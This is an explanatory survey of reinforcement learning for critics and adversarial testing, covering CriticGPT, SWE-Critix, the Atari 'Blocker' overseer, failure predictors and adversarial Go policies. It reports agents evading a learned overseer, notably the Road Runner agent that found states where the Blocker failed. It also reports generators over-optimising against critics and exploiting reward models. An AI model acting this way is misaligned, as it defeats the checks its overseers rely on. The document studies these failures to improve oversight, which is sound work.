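# Reinforcement learning to catch bad model outputs that were never seen in training: promise and limits

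## Why unseen failures are hard to catch, and what reinforcement learning might add

In AI, a critic is a model or program that judges the output of another model, the generator. The judgement can be a score, a verdict, a written critique or a test that the output must pass. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning also use "critic" to mean an internal estimate of future reward.) Developers use critics to filter answers before a person sees them, to flag code for human review, and to supply the training signal for the next generator. In all three uses, the critic has to judge outputs that were absent from its own training, and some of them are bad in ways that its training data did not cover. Reinforcement learning might help a critic catch such failures, but it can also train a generator to get past the critic.

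In one coding task, a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. The chatbot's code converts the requested path to its full form and checks whether it begins with "/safedir". The function opens /safedir/notes.txt and refuses /etc/passwd, so a quick test finds nothing wrong. But it also opens /safedir_old/passwords.txt, which begins with the same eight characters. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to introduce CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review code. CriticGPT's critique pointed out the problem with similarly named directories and another with symbolic links, which are entries inside a directory that can redirect to a place outside it.

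The chatbot is the generator in this example and CriticGPT is the critic. A reward is a number that scores one output during training, for instance +1 for a correct complaint about the code. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or outputs in a model's training and those that come later. It occurs when a company uses a critic trained on short Python functions to check a payment system written in Java, or when the company replaces the chatbot with a better one. An unseen failure is a bad output of a kind missing from the critic's training data.

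### How a critic learns from reward

In reinforcement learning (RL) a model produces outputs and receives a reward for each, and the training procedure changes the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, applied this to a language model of 30 billion parameters that judges coding agents, systems that work through a code repository in many steps to fix a reported issue. Their loop is about as plain as such a loop can be:

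1. The critic reads the issue and the record of the agent's attempt, with its commands, edits and test output.
2. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a yes or a no: did the agent resolve the issue?
3. A program compares this verdict with the result of the unit tests for that attempt (small programs that run the code and check what comes out). A match earns +1 and a mismatch −1.
4. An update raises the probability of the better-rewarded responses and lowers that of the others.

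Hu and Chong updated the critic with GRPO, a common algorithm. The critic answers the same case eight times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the eight. If six verdicts are right and two wrong, the average is +0.5, so each right verdict scores 0.5 above it and each wrong one 1.5 below. If all eight earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the critic learns nothing from the case. Training maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where x is the case, y the critic's response and r the reward. The second term is a penalty that grows as the critic π drifts from π₀, the model it started from.

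Supervised learning from labelled examples needs more from the annotator than RL does. A person or a stronger model writes the correct response, and training raises the probability of that exact text. One can also train on the label alone, but then nothing shapes the reasoning that should lead to it. Hu and Chong began with a supervised stage of this kind. They had GPT-5.5 compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explain what made the difference, then trained the critic to reproduce 10,390 of these analyses. Those cases made up 8.7% of the training data. The rest had only a test result, which is all RL requires.

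Recall is the share of bad outputs that the critic flags, and precision is the share of its flags that point to a real fault. The test set held 43,445 attempts at issues that Hu and Chong had kept out of training, and 14,704 of the attempts had failed.

| Critic | Accuracy | Recall on failed attempts | Precision of its flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57% | 0.3% | 75% |
| After supervised training | 66% | 62% | 49% |
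| After supervised training and RL | 78% | 64% | 69% |

Accuracy makes the supervised critic look better than it was, since approving every attempt would also have reached 66%. The RL stage barely changed recall but reduced false alarms. The critic raised 13,668 flags, down from 18,582, and caught slightly more failures. It still missed more than a third of the failed attempts. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from RL itself, because the RL stage used more than ten times as many cases as the supervised stage and ran for 533 hours rather than 15.

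RL can also train a searcher, a model rewarded for producing failures that the critic can then learn from. In the file example, a searcher would score each time it wrote a path check that the critic approved and a hidden attack then broke. AI safety researchers were discussing such adversaries by early 2018. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made them part of a larger programme, in which human feedback trains a reward model, meaning a critic that returns a number, and the reward model then trains an agent by RL. On tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, agents from an earlier round help with the evaluation. Leike and colleagues expected problems from distribution shift, from loopholes in the reward model, and from outcomes so harmful that an agent must avoid them without ever having tried them. One of their remedies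 was to train agents to red-team the reward model, meaning to search for its weaknesses, and to have people review the finds and add them to the training data.

### Five kinds of unseen failure

A critic can meet something unseen in several quite different ways, and success against one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

1. *New inputs with familiar faults.* The critic knows the prefix mistake from file paths and now meets it in a function that checks web addresses. The SWE-Critix test belongs here. Its issues were new, but the same generator, working through the same software, had produced both the training attempts and the test attempts.
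2. *Subtler faults.* The type is familiar and the instance is harder to spot, as the symbolic link is harder to spot than the neighbouring directory. McAleese and colleagues produced such cases on purpose. They paid contractors to plant bugs in code and asked them to check that a current critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries.
3. *Faults from a stronger generator.* The critic learned from the mistakes of one model and now reads the work of a better one.
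4. *Outputs selected or optimised to fool the critic.* Someone draws many candidates and keeps the one that the critic rates highest, or trains the generator on the critic's scores.
5. *Faults of a new type.* Every fault in training was a wrong condition in the code, and the new one is a matter of timing: another program swaps the file in the instant between the check and the opening.

Even familiar faults are hard to catch in new inputs. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, a 2025 paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, describes detectors that score well on held-out examples from their own dataset by exploiting spurious correlations in it. A detector can therefore score well on such examples while having learned little about vulnerabilities.

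In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and judge one another's solutions. As the generators grew stronger, the judges rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong solutions and accepted a slightly larger share of the right ones. So the errors that a stronger generator still makes are harder to find. The judges were general-purpose models with no special training as critics, and the study does not show how much such training would have helped.

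Selecting outputs with a critic can let bad ones through even when nobody intends to deceive it. Suppose a critic misses only 1% of bad outputs. Among 100 independent bad candidates, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a procedure that keeps whatever the critic approves will keep any it misses. The critic's miss rate is still 1%, but its errors have helped determine which outputs are kept.

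### Rare faults and the limits of testing

Many of the failures that matter most are rare, and rarity does more harm to precision than intuition suggests. Take a million outputs of which 100 are bad, and a critic with 90% recall that raises a false alarm on 1% of the good outputs. It catches 90 of the bad ones. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. The reviewer who receives its 10,089 flags will find 90 real faults among them, so precision is 0.9%. In general, if b is the share of bad outputs, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate,

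precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

For half the flags to be right, this critic's false-alarm rate would have to drop from one in a hundred to about one in 11,000. The formula also shows how much reported precision depends on the share of failures in the test set. In the SWE-Critix data, a third of the attempts were failures. The trained critic wrongly flagged about 15% of the good attempts, and its precision was 69%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, but only one failure in a thousand attempts, its precision would be 0.4%.

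Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the system passes all n tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most one in a thousand takes about three thousand tests without a failure, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million.

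The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. If three thousand ordinary file requests go through the faulty path check and none does any harm, the resulting bound is sound for ordinary requests but does not apply to someone who types /safedir_old on purpose.

This is the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) explain that which one matters depends on the stakes. Good average performance is the goal in a low-stakes setting, where no single action is catastrophic, but a high-stakes setting allows catastrophic outcomes, so worst-case failures must be avoided. For high-stakes settings they propose adversarial training, which means generating examples that make the model fail and then training on them.

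*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 outline of how a developer might argue that a system is safe, relies on an average-case guarantee for low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are tolerable and continued training during deployment can keep the error rate low. But *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that such a guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. High average skill doesn't rule out serious weaknesses either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites game-playing systems of the AlphaZero family, which are superhuman at Go but still highly vulnerable to an opponent that searches for their weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid sampling altogether. Its plan, not yet realised, is to estimate from a model's internal workings how often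 the model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

### What reward can teach, and what it cannot

Reinforcement learning might help with unseen failures because it rewards a critic for reaching the right verdict, whatever method it uses. A critic trained to copy annotated examples may learn a shortcut, such as treating Python's "startswith" in a path check as a bad sign. Reinforcement learning also rewards this shortcut as long as the training cases resemble one another. Once the cases vary enough, the shortcut starts to produce wrong verdicts, and the critic gets more reward for inventing an awkward path and tracing it through the code. A critic that has learned to do this has some chance of catching a fault that no annotator ever labelled.

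There is evidence that RL generalises better than supervised training, though much of it concerns doing tasks rather than judging them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reports that models trained by RL coped with changed rules and visual conditions, while supervised models fell back on what they had memorised. Supervised training was still needed first to make the models answer in a stable format. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (Adnan, Srun and Kuhn, 2026) tests a task closer to a critic's work. Models had to name the type of security weakness in Python code, with a penalty that took account of where the answer stood in a standard taxonomy of weaknesses. Under distribution shift, the RL version succeeded, while the supervised versions did worse than the model had done before any training.

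Other results are less favorable to RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generally generalizes better than supervised training, but notes that small models can reason better after supervised training on a stronger model's answers than after RL. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) isolated the effect of adding RL after supervised training. Their model diagnosed faults in broken training runs of AI systems, and a program graded the diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 1. On a split with altered surface forms and variants of the tasks, the base model scored 0.340, and supervised training raised the score to 0.855. Adding RL raised it by another third of a percentage point, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68 points. RL produced no detectable gain on tasks like those in training.

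A single study of a 3-billion-parameter model with 60 RL steps, flawless demonstrations and a rather mild shift is limited evidence. The explanation that Sagtani and Garg offer, as a hypothesis, matters more than the number. After supervised training, the remaining errors were mostly systematic. Of the 163 tasks in the shifted split where the model still lost points, 89 got the same score on all three samples. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. If the hypothesis is right, it also applies to new types of fault, because a critic that misses such a fault in all eight tries gives the algorithm no success to reinforce. RL would then strengthen checks that the critic already makes sometimes, and would seldom create new ones.

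Another reason for hope is that judging may be easier than doing, which Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed for many tasks. *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark of difficult mathematics, seems to support this. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. However, a model that approved every step would judge correctly only the steps that were right, so its two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows that the models do better than approving everything, but not that they find errors reliably. For coding agents, the Qwen Team (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that producing an elaborate candidate solution has become easy and that checking it is now the harder problem.

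At a failure rate of one in a million, random sampling needs a million tries on average to find one failure. A searcher rewarded for finding failures can concentrate its tries where it has already had some success, and so reach cases that ordinary testing would almost never reach. It needs some early success, though, because a reward that is zero on every attempt can't guide the search.

However, reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to confirm faults. In the path check example, if the unit tests include no directory with a similar name, the faulty code passes and a critic that correctly objects to it receives −1. If this happens often enough, the critic learns to approve the faults that the tests miss. Human confirmation is also imperfect. McAleese and colleagues observed that contractors may struggle to validate a critique that makes an obscure claim, and critics also report bugs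 that do not exist. Planting bugs in the code provides known faults to check against, but only of the kinds that people think to plant.

A searcher can earn full reward by repeating one reliable trick, so training does not push it to find others unless its designers also reward variety. If it finds no failures, the critic may be sound or the searcher may be weak. The 3/n bound cannot distinguish these cases, because the searcher's attempts are not independent draws from the inputs that users will send. Any failures it does find must also be reviewed. Leike and colleagues conceded that even if adversarial training solved the problem, the human feedback it required might be too expensive.

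The last difficulty is that, when the critic supplies the reward, training pushes the generator towards outputs that the critic overrates. The critic's score can then keep rising while true quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation. Leike and colleagues noted that agents had learned to exploit reward models that were frozen during training, and recommended collecting human feedback while the agent learns, so that people can correct loopholes as they appear. The Qwen Team draw the stronger conclusion from their own work on coding agents that no fixed reward function stays effective as the generator improves, and that the critic has to keep developing alongside it.

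## Atari games and simulators: learned overseers and failure predictors

Three papers from 2017 to 2019 report some of the earliest experiments with learned oversight. They either set a fixed critic against a generator that kept learning or tried to predict failures in advance. They used video games and simulators, where a catastrophe does no real harm and a program can count every one. The generators were agents that played a game or controlled a simulated body, and their outputs were actions. All three papers trained the agents with RL but used supervised learning for the classifiers that judged them, based on records of what had gone wrong, or what a person had blocked, while agents were learning. The one partial exception is a warning signal that a 2019 paper took from the disagreement among several RL-trained networks. These experiments are therefore evidence about how well critics handle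 unseen failures and how an RL agent affects the critic that restrains it, but not about whether RL makes a better critic.

### A classifier that imitates a human overseer

An ordinary RL agent finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to avoid this by placing a person between the agent and the game. They counted an action as catastrophic if the person found it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The procedure had three steps:

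1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, the game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers pause the game and train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it.
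3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. To favor recall over precision, Saunders and colleagues could start with a very low threshold, which blocked many safe actions, and raise it until the agent could learn the game.

Nobody minds if an Atari agent dies, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe in each game.

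| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Over 10,000 catastrophes (0.005 deaths per frame) | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

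An agent could avoid each of these catastrophes at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognize when one was imminent but did not have to play well. The method would be much less useful against an error that becomes fatal only hundreds of frames later.

In Pong, the Blocker handled situations that were missing from its training data. Evans explains in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk about the project, that the data contained no frames with the paddle closer to the zone than a certain distance, because the person had always stepped in by then. The Blocker still blocked every downward move from closer in, though it also needlessly blocked most upward moves there. Saunders and colleagues then attached the same Blocker to agents with other designs, and to one that they had previously rewarded for entering the zone, and it stopped every catastrophe.

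A count of zero catastrophes in ordinary play is limited evidence that the Blocker is reliable. Once the Pong agent had learned to stay out of the zone, it tried to enter about once in 100,000 frames, so ten million frames contain only about a hundred attempts. If the Blocker stops all of them, then by the 3/n rule we can conclude only that it misses fewer than about 3% of attempts. The agent that sought out catastrophes was therefore a more useful test than many more hours of ordinary play would have been.

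Penalties alone were less safe than blocking. When the agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe but nothing stopped it from causing one, its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any game. In Pong the cause was forgetting, because an agent that avoids the zone stops seeing examples of the penalty, and further training can then undo what it has learned. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, it stopped attempting catastrophes. The Blocker did not forget because its training had ended.

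### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed. RL agents tend to discover that they can score more by dying at the right time on Level 1 and repeating part of it than by playing the harder Level 2. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and the death rate stayed low apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent began to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

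This required no planning. The agent explored partly at random, receiving a penalty when the Blocker caught a fatal move and extra points when the Blocker missed one, so RL made the missed moves more likely. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. They presume that the Blocker failed at the top of the screen because that area looks unlike the rest of the game.

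However, unfamiliar states seem to have been only part of the problem. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames that had trained the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which still meant about one death in every 10,000 frames. Since they had added no new examples, human errors in the original labels must have caused much of the failure.

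Road Runner differed from Pong in at least two relevant ways. The agent could cause a catastrophe in more ways, and these looked less alike, so a few hours of early play covered a smaller share of them. The game also kept rewarding the agent for getting past the Blocker, whereas the Pong agent that sought out the zone had learned to do so beforehand, in a modified game. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and a simple Blocker might have failed in Pong too if the game had rewarded every successful entry into the zone.

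### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with the formula C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs per frame, ρ is the number of frames the person must watch for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 frames and 120 catastrophes, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

The figure is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes all the time. A trained Pong agent attempts one about every 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. The examples needed to train a critic therefore take longer to collect when the generator is safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, whose many rooms agents reach only slowly, the researchers estimated that the watching would take at least a year.

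In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay at the left of the screen, where it received no penalties, and so produced hardly any examples of shooting the other two barriers. Waiting for more would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. They could do this because they already knew which catastrophes were missing from the data.

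The method still saved considerable labour. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125. At that labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The agent acted on only every fourth frame, which may explain the lower figure.

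One way to fix an outdated Blocker is to bring the person back whenever the agent's behaviour changes. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training robots by RL in the real world, gives most of this work to a second agent, with a person as backup. This agent decides when to take over, which corrective action to use and when to return control, and it learns online together with the robot's policy. The overseer is therefore not fixed, unlike the Blocker that the Road Runner agent had 16 million frames to get around, but its mistakes can also change during training.

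### Uncertainty as a warning sign

If a person is to step in only when the agent reaches something unfamiliar, the system needs a way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Saunders and colleagues set a demanding standard, which is that for any new catastrophe the system must either block the action or make sure a person is watching.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied how agents behave in unfamiliar surroundings. The first version, a workshop paper, covered gridworlds, and a later version added the platform game CoinRun. Each gridworld was a five-by-five board of squares with an agent, a goal worth +1 and one square of lava worth −1. In the harder of two variants, the agent saw only the squares around it and uncovered the map as it moved.

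The agents trained on between one and 1,000 boards and then had a single attempt at each new one. The new boards came from the same distribution as the training boards and the hazard was always lava, so this tested new inputs but not new kinds of failure. Standard agents still walked into the lava on some new boards, even after learning to play near-optimally on 1,000 training boards.

Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. The first was an ensemble of nine networks, trained by RL from different starting points. Each network estimated the value of every action, and the agent acted on the average of those estimates. In one of their examples, the agent would have stepped into the lava if it had followed a single network, but it avoided the lava by following the average. The second remedy was a catastrophe classifier, similar to the Blocker but without the human labels.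 It was trained by supervised learning on the agent's own record of which moves had ended in lava. During the test, the classifier rejected any move it rated too dangerous, and the agent tried its next-best one. If the classifier rejected every move, the episode ended.

Both remedies made catastrophes significantly rarer, but neither eliminated them. With more than 100 training boards, agents that used the classifier reached the goal less often than standard agents, possibly because false alarms ended episodes that were going well.

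In CoinRun, where an agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin, similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes. However, the ensemble's uncertainty helped predict whether a catastrophe would happen within the next few steps, and Kenton and colleagues propose using this signal to call for human help. The human would have to respond very quickly, because a few steps of a game at normal speed take less than the 0.8 seconds that the person overseeing Pong needed for an average frame. A signal that is useful on average also falls well short of the standard that Saunders and colleagues had set.

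*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested letting an agent ask an expert agent for help. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, but in the test it could be elsewhere. The agent asked for help when its confidence in its preferred action fell below a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of its confidence in training. Asking for help always improved its results, even when it asked very rarely.

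But the agent usually asked at the wrong moment. Most of its requests came at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, although that position was what had changed since training. The agent became uncertain only after making its mistake, so an overseer relying on this signal would intervene too late if the mistake could not be undone.

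RL can train a policy to decide when to ask an expert for help. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for this decision, includes such policies alongside detectors of unusual inputs. It covers CoinRun, grid navigation and simulated robot tasks.

Robotics now has methods much like the Blocker. One of them, the latent safety filter, overrides a robot's action when a learned model of the world predicts that the action will lead to failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, point out that such a filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar, dangerous situation as safe. Their version also treats high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard and steers the robot away from it. In simulation and on a real robot arm, it detected potentially unsafe situations in advance and proposed safe, familiar actions.

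Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how much uncertainty is too much. It sets a threshold from held-out data so that a chosen share of familiar cases falls below it, which limits false alarms in familiar situations. It can't guarantee that every new hazard will produce high uncertainty. The CoinRun agent, for example, was fully confident when it passed the coin.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains detectors without any examples of failure. The detectors learn what a robot's normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when a run departs from it. In simulation and on real robots, they separated failed runs from successful ones better than the simpler scores they were compared with, which classified most runs as successes. The robots had learned by imitation, not RL, so no reward was pushing them towards failures the detectors would miss.

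### Using weak agents to find the failures of strong ones

A developer can also search for failures before deploying an agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) first measured how much random testing it would take to find failures in two simulators. In one, an agent drove a car on randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent kept a humanoid body standing, and a fall counted as a failure. After about 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 random test episodes would still have left about a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

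With so few failures, a classifier has almost nothing to learn from, but the same agent had fallen much more often earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting position, stage of training and outcome of those earlier episodes, and used supervised learning to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from a given start. To search for failures, they drew a batch of starting positions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

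| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The figures are medians over five agents. The time savings were smaller because the predictor needs training. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

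The predictor did more than memorize old failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting positions from which the agent had failed in training. For the median humanoid agent, this took 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one of the five it found none, even though that agent could still fall. Replay can miss failures because an agent can learn to handle the particular cases it has met and still have the underlying weakness.

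### Importance sampling

The search favours difficult starts, so it produces a far higher failure rate than normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that are drawn too often. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails on 1% of those and never elsewhere. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. If a tester makes half of the starts hard, hard starts appear 50 times as often as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/50. In 10,000 episodes the tester expects 50 failures, which have a combined weight of one, so the expected estimate is one in 10,000. With random testing, the tester would expect only one failure in 10,000 episodes, so the estimate would be less reliable.

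Let p(x) be the normal probability density of a start x and q(x) the density that the tester uses. Each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes. The estimate is correct on average for any q that includes every start from which the agent can fail, so the choice among these affects only how widely the estimate varies. If f(x) is the true chance of failure from x, the variance depends on the integral of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Since f is unknown, Uesato and colleagues use their predictor in its place.

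They also measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. The predictor reduced the number from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These savings are much smaller than those in the search, because an estimate has to cover every sort of failure while a search needs to find only one. They could check the estimates because in simulation, unlike with real cars, they could run enough random episodes to measure the true rates directly, 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

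Better estimates also help a developer choose between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable.

### When strong agents fail in new ways

All of this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a simple case in which the chance of failure is f(x, θ) = g(x)·h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the start x and h(θ) is the fragility of the agent θ. If an early agent is a thousand times more fragile than the final one, it supplies a thousand times as many failures from which to learn g. Even a large error in the predictor's estimate of h does no harm, because it scales the prediction for every start by the same factor and so changes neither the ranking of the starts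 nor the proportions in which the tester samples them.

If the final agent fails for a reason that no weaker agent shared, g doesn't help predict that failure. The search then concentrates on the wrong starts, and with a limited number of episodes the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in that case. They suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and for the humanoid they used a predictor that assigns a higher risk to starts unlike any in its data. Neither precaution helps much with a very rare failure from a start that looks ordinary.

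How often the assumption holds probably depends on the domain. A body that is hard to balance from some position is hard for good and bad controllers alike. The assumption is more doubtful for language models, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges missed more of the errors made by stronger generators. The search also covered only starts that the simulator would produce on its own, so it left out deliberate opponents like those that researchers later trained against Go programs.

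Later work scores such methods more strictly. INDAGO, a successor to this approach, trains a predictor on an agent's training log and starts its search from the failures recorded there. *DreamTest* (2026) identifies two problems with the usual evaluation. A label may be out of date because the final agent no longer fails in that situation, and a search that starts from known failures may find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures. Its own predictor uses a learned model of the environment to predict how an episode would unfold. By the stricter count, this predictor's best combinations with search algorithms found more failures on average across three benchmarks. The first problem does not affect the results of Uesato and colleagues, because their search ended only when the final agent failed.

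A learned predictor may not always be necessary. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) presents PRT, a method that relies on insight into where a task tends to produce failures. By default it tests the most extreme conditions first, and it spreads its tests out. PRT was consistently among the fastest of five methods to find a first failure in three test subjects, and its test cases were the most diverse. It is therefore a low-effort alternative when people already have a good idea where an agent will struggle. It is less useful for finding failures nobody has thought of, and, like the search of Uesato and colleagues, it can test only conditions its designers have allowed to vary.

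## Go: programs trained to find the failures of a superhuman player

In the simulators of Uesato and colleagues, the search chose a starting position and had no influence after that. An opponent in a board game acts on every turn, so it can steer play towards positions the other side handles badly. Researchers have used such opponents to look for failures in programs that play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

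### How KataGo judges a position

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches several turns ahead through promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Each pass through these continuations is called a visit, and more visits make the search more thorough. Training on the self-play games shifts the move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and the estimated chance of winning towards the actual result.

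KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is learned from the results of games, so its labels can't contain the kind of mistakes a tired overseer made in Road Runner. The estimate is a critic in the textbook sense, but it judges positions in KataGo's own games rather than another model's work, so Go is only an analogy for oversight. The Go experiments still test whether RL can find the errors of a very strong learned judge, and whether training on those errors removes them.

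### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose only goal is to beat one particular opponent, the victim. They call the procedure victim-play:

1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which learns nothing from the games.
2. During its own search, the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
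3. Training uses only the turns on which the adversary moved, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a harder victim, first a later version of KataGo and then the same version with more search.

The last step gives the adversary the early successes it needs for its search. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not let the adversary use the network's weights.

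The first adversary won on a technicality. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

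The researchers repeated victim-play against the patched version and produced an adversary with a different strategy. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

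This adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player can easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of such a game, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

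People can copy this cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later defence work, reports that human amateurs can win with the pattern too.

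Other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but amateurs can beat the adversary, and a program that weak would normally win no games against such opponents. People have since used the attack to beat both programs and several others.

RL found weaknesses in KataGo that ordinary use and simple hand-written attacks had missed. Players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. They also tried several hand-written attacks, and none worked well against the patched program.

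The results also bear on using weak agents to find the failures of strong ones. An adversary that beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, and the one that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one. KataGo had different weaknesses at different stages of training, so its early failures would have been a bad guide to its later ones. The early versions were still useful as practice opponents.

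### Adding the failures to KataGo's training

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the cyclic attack.

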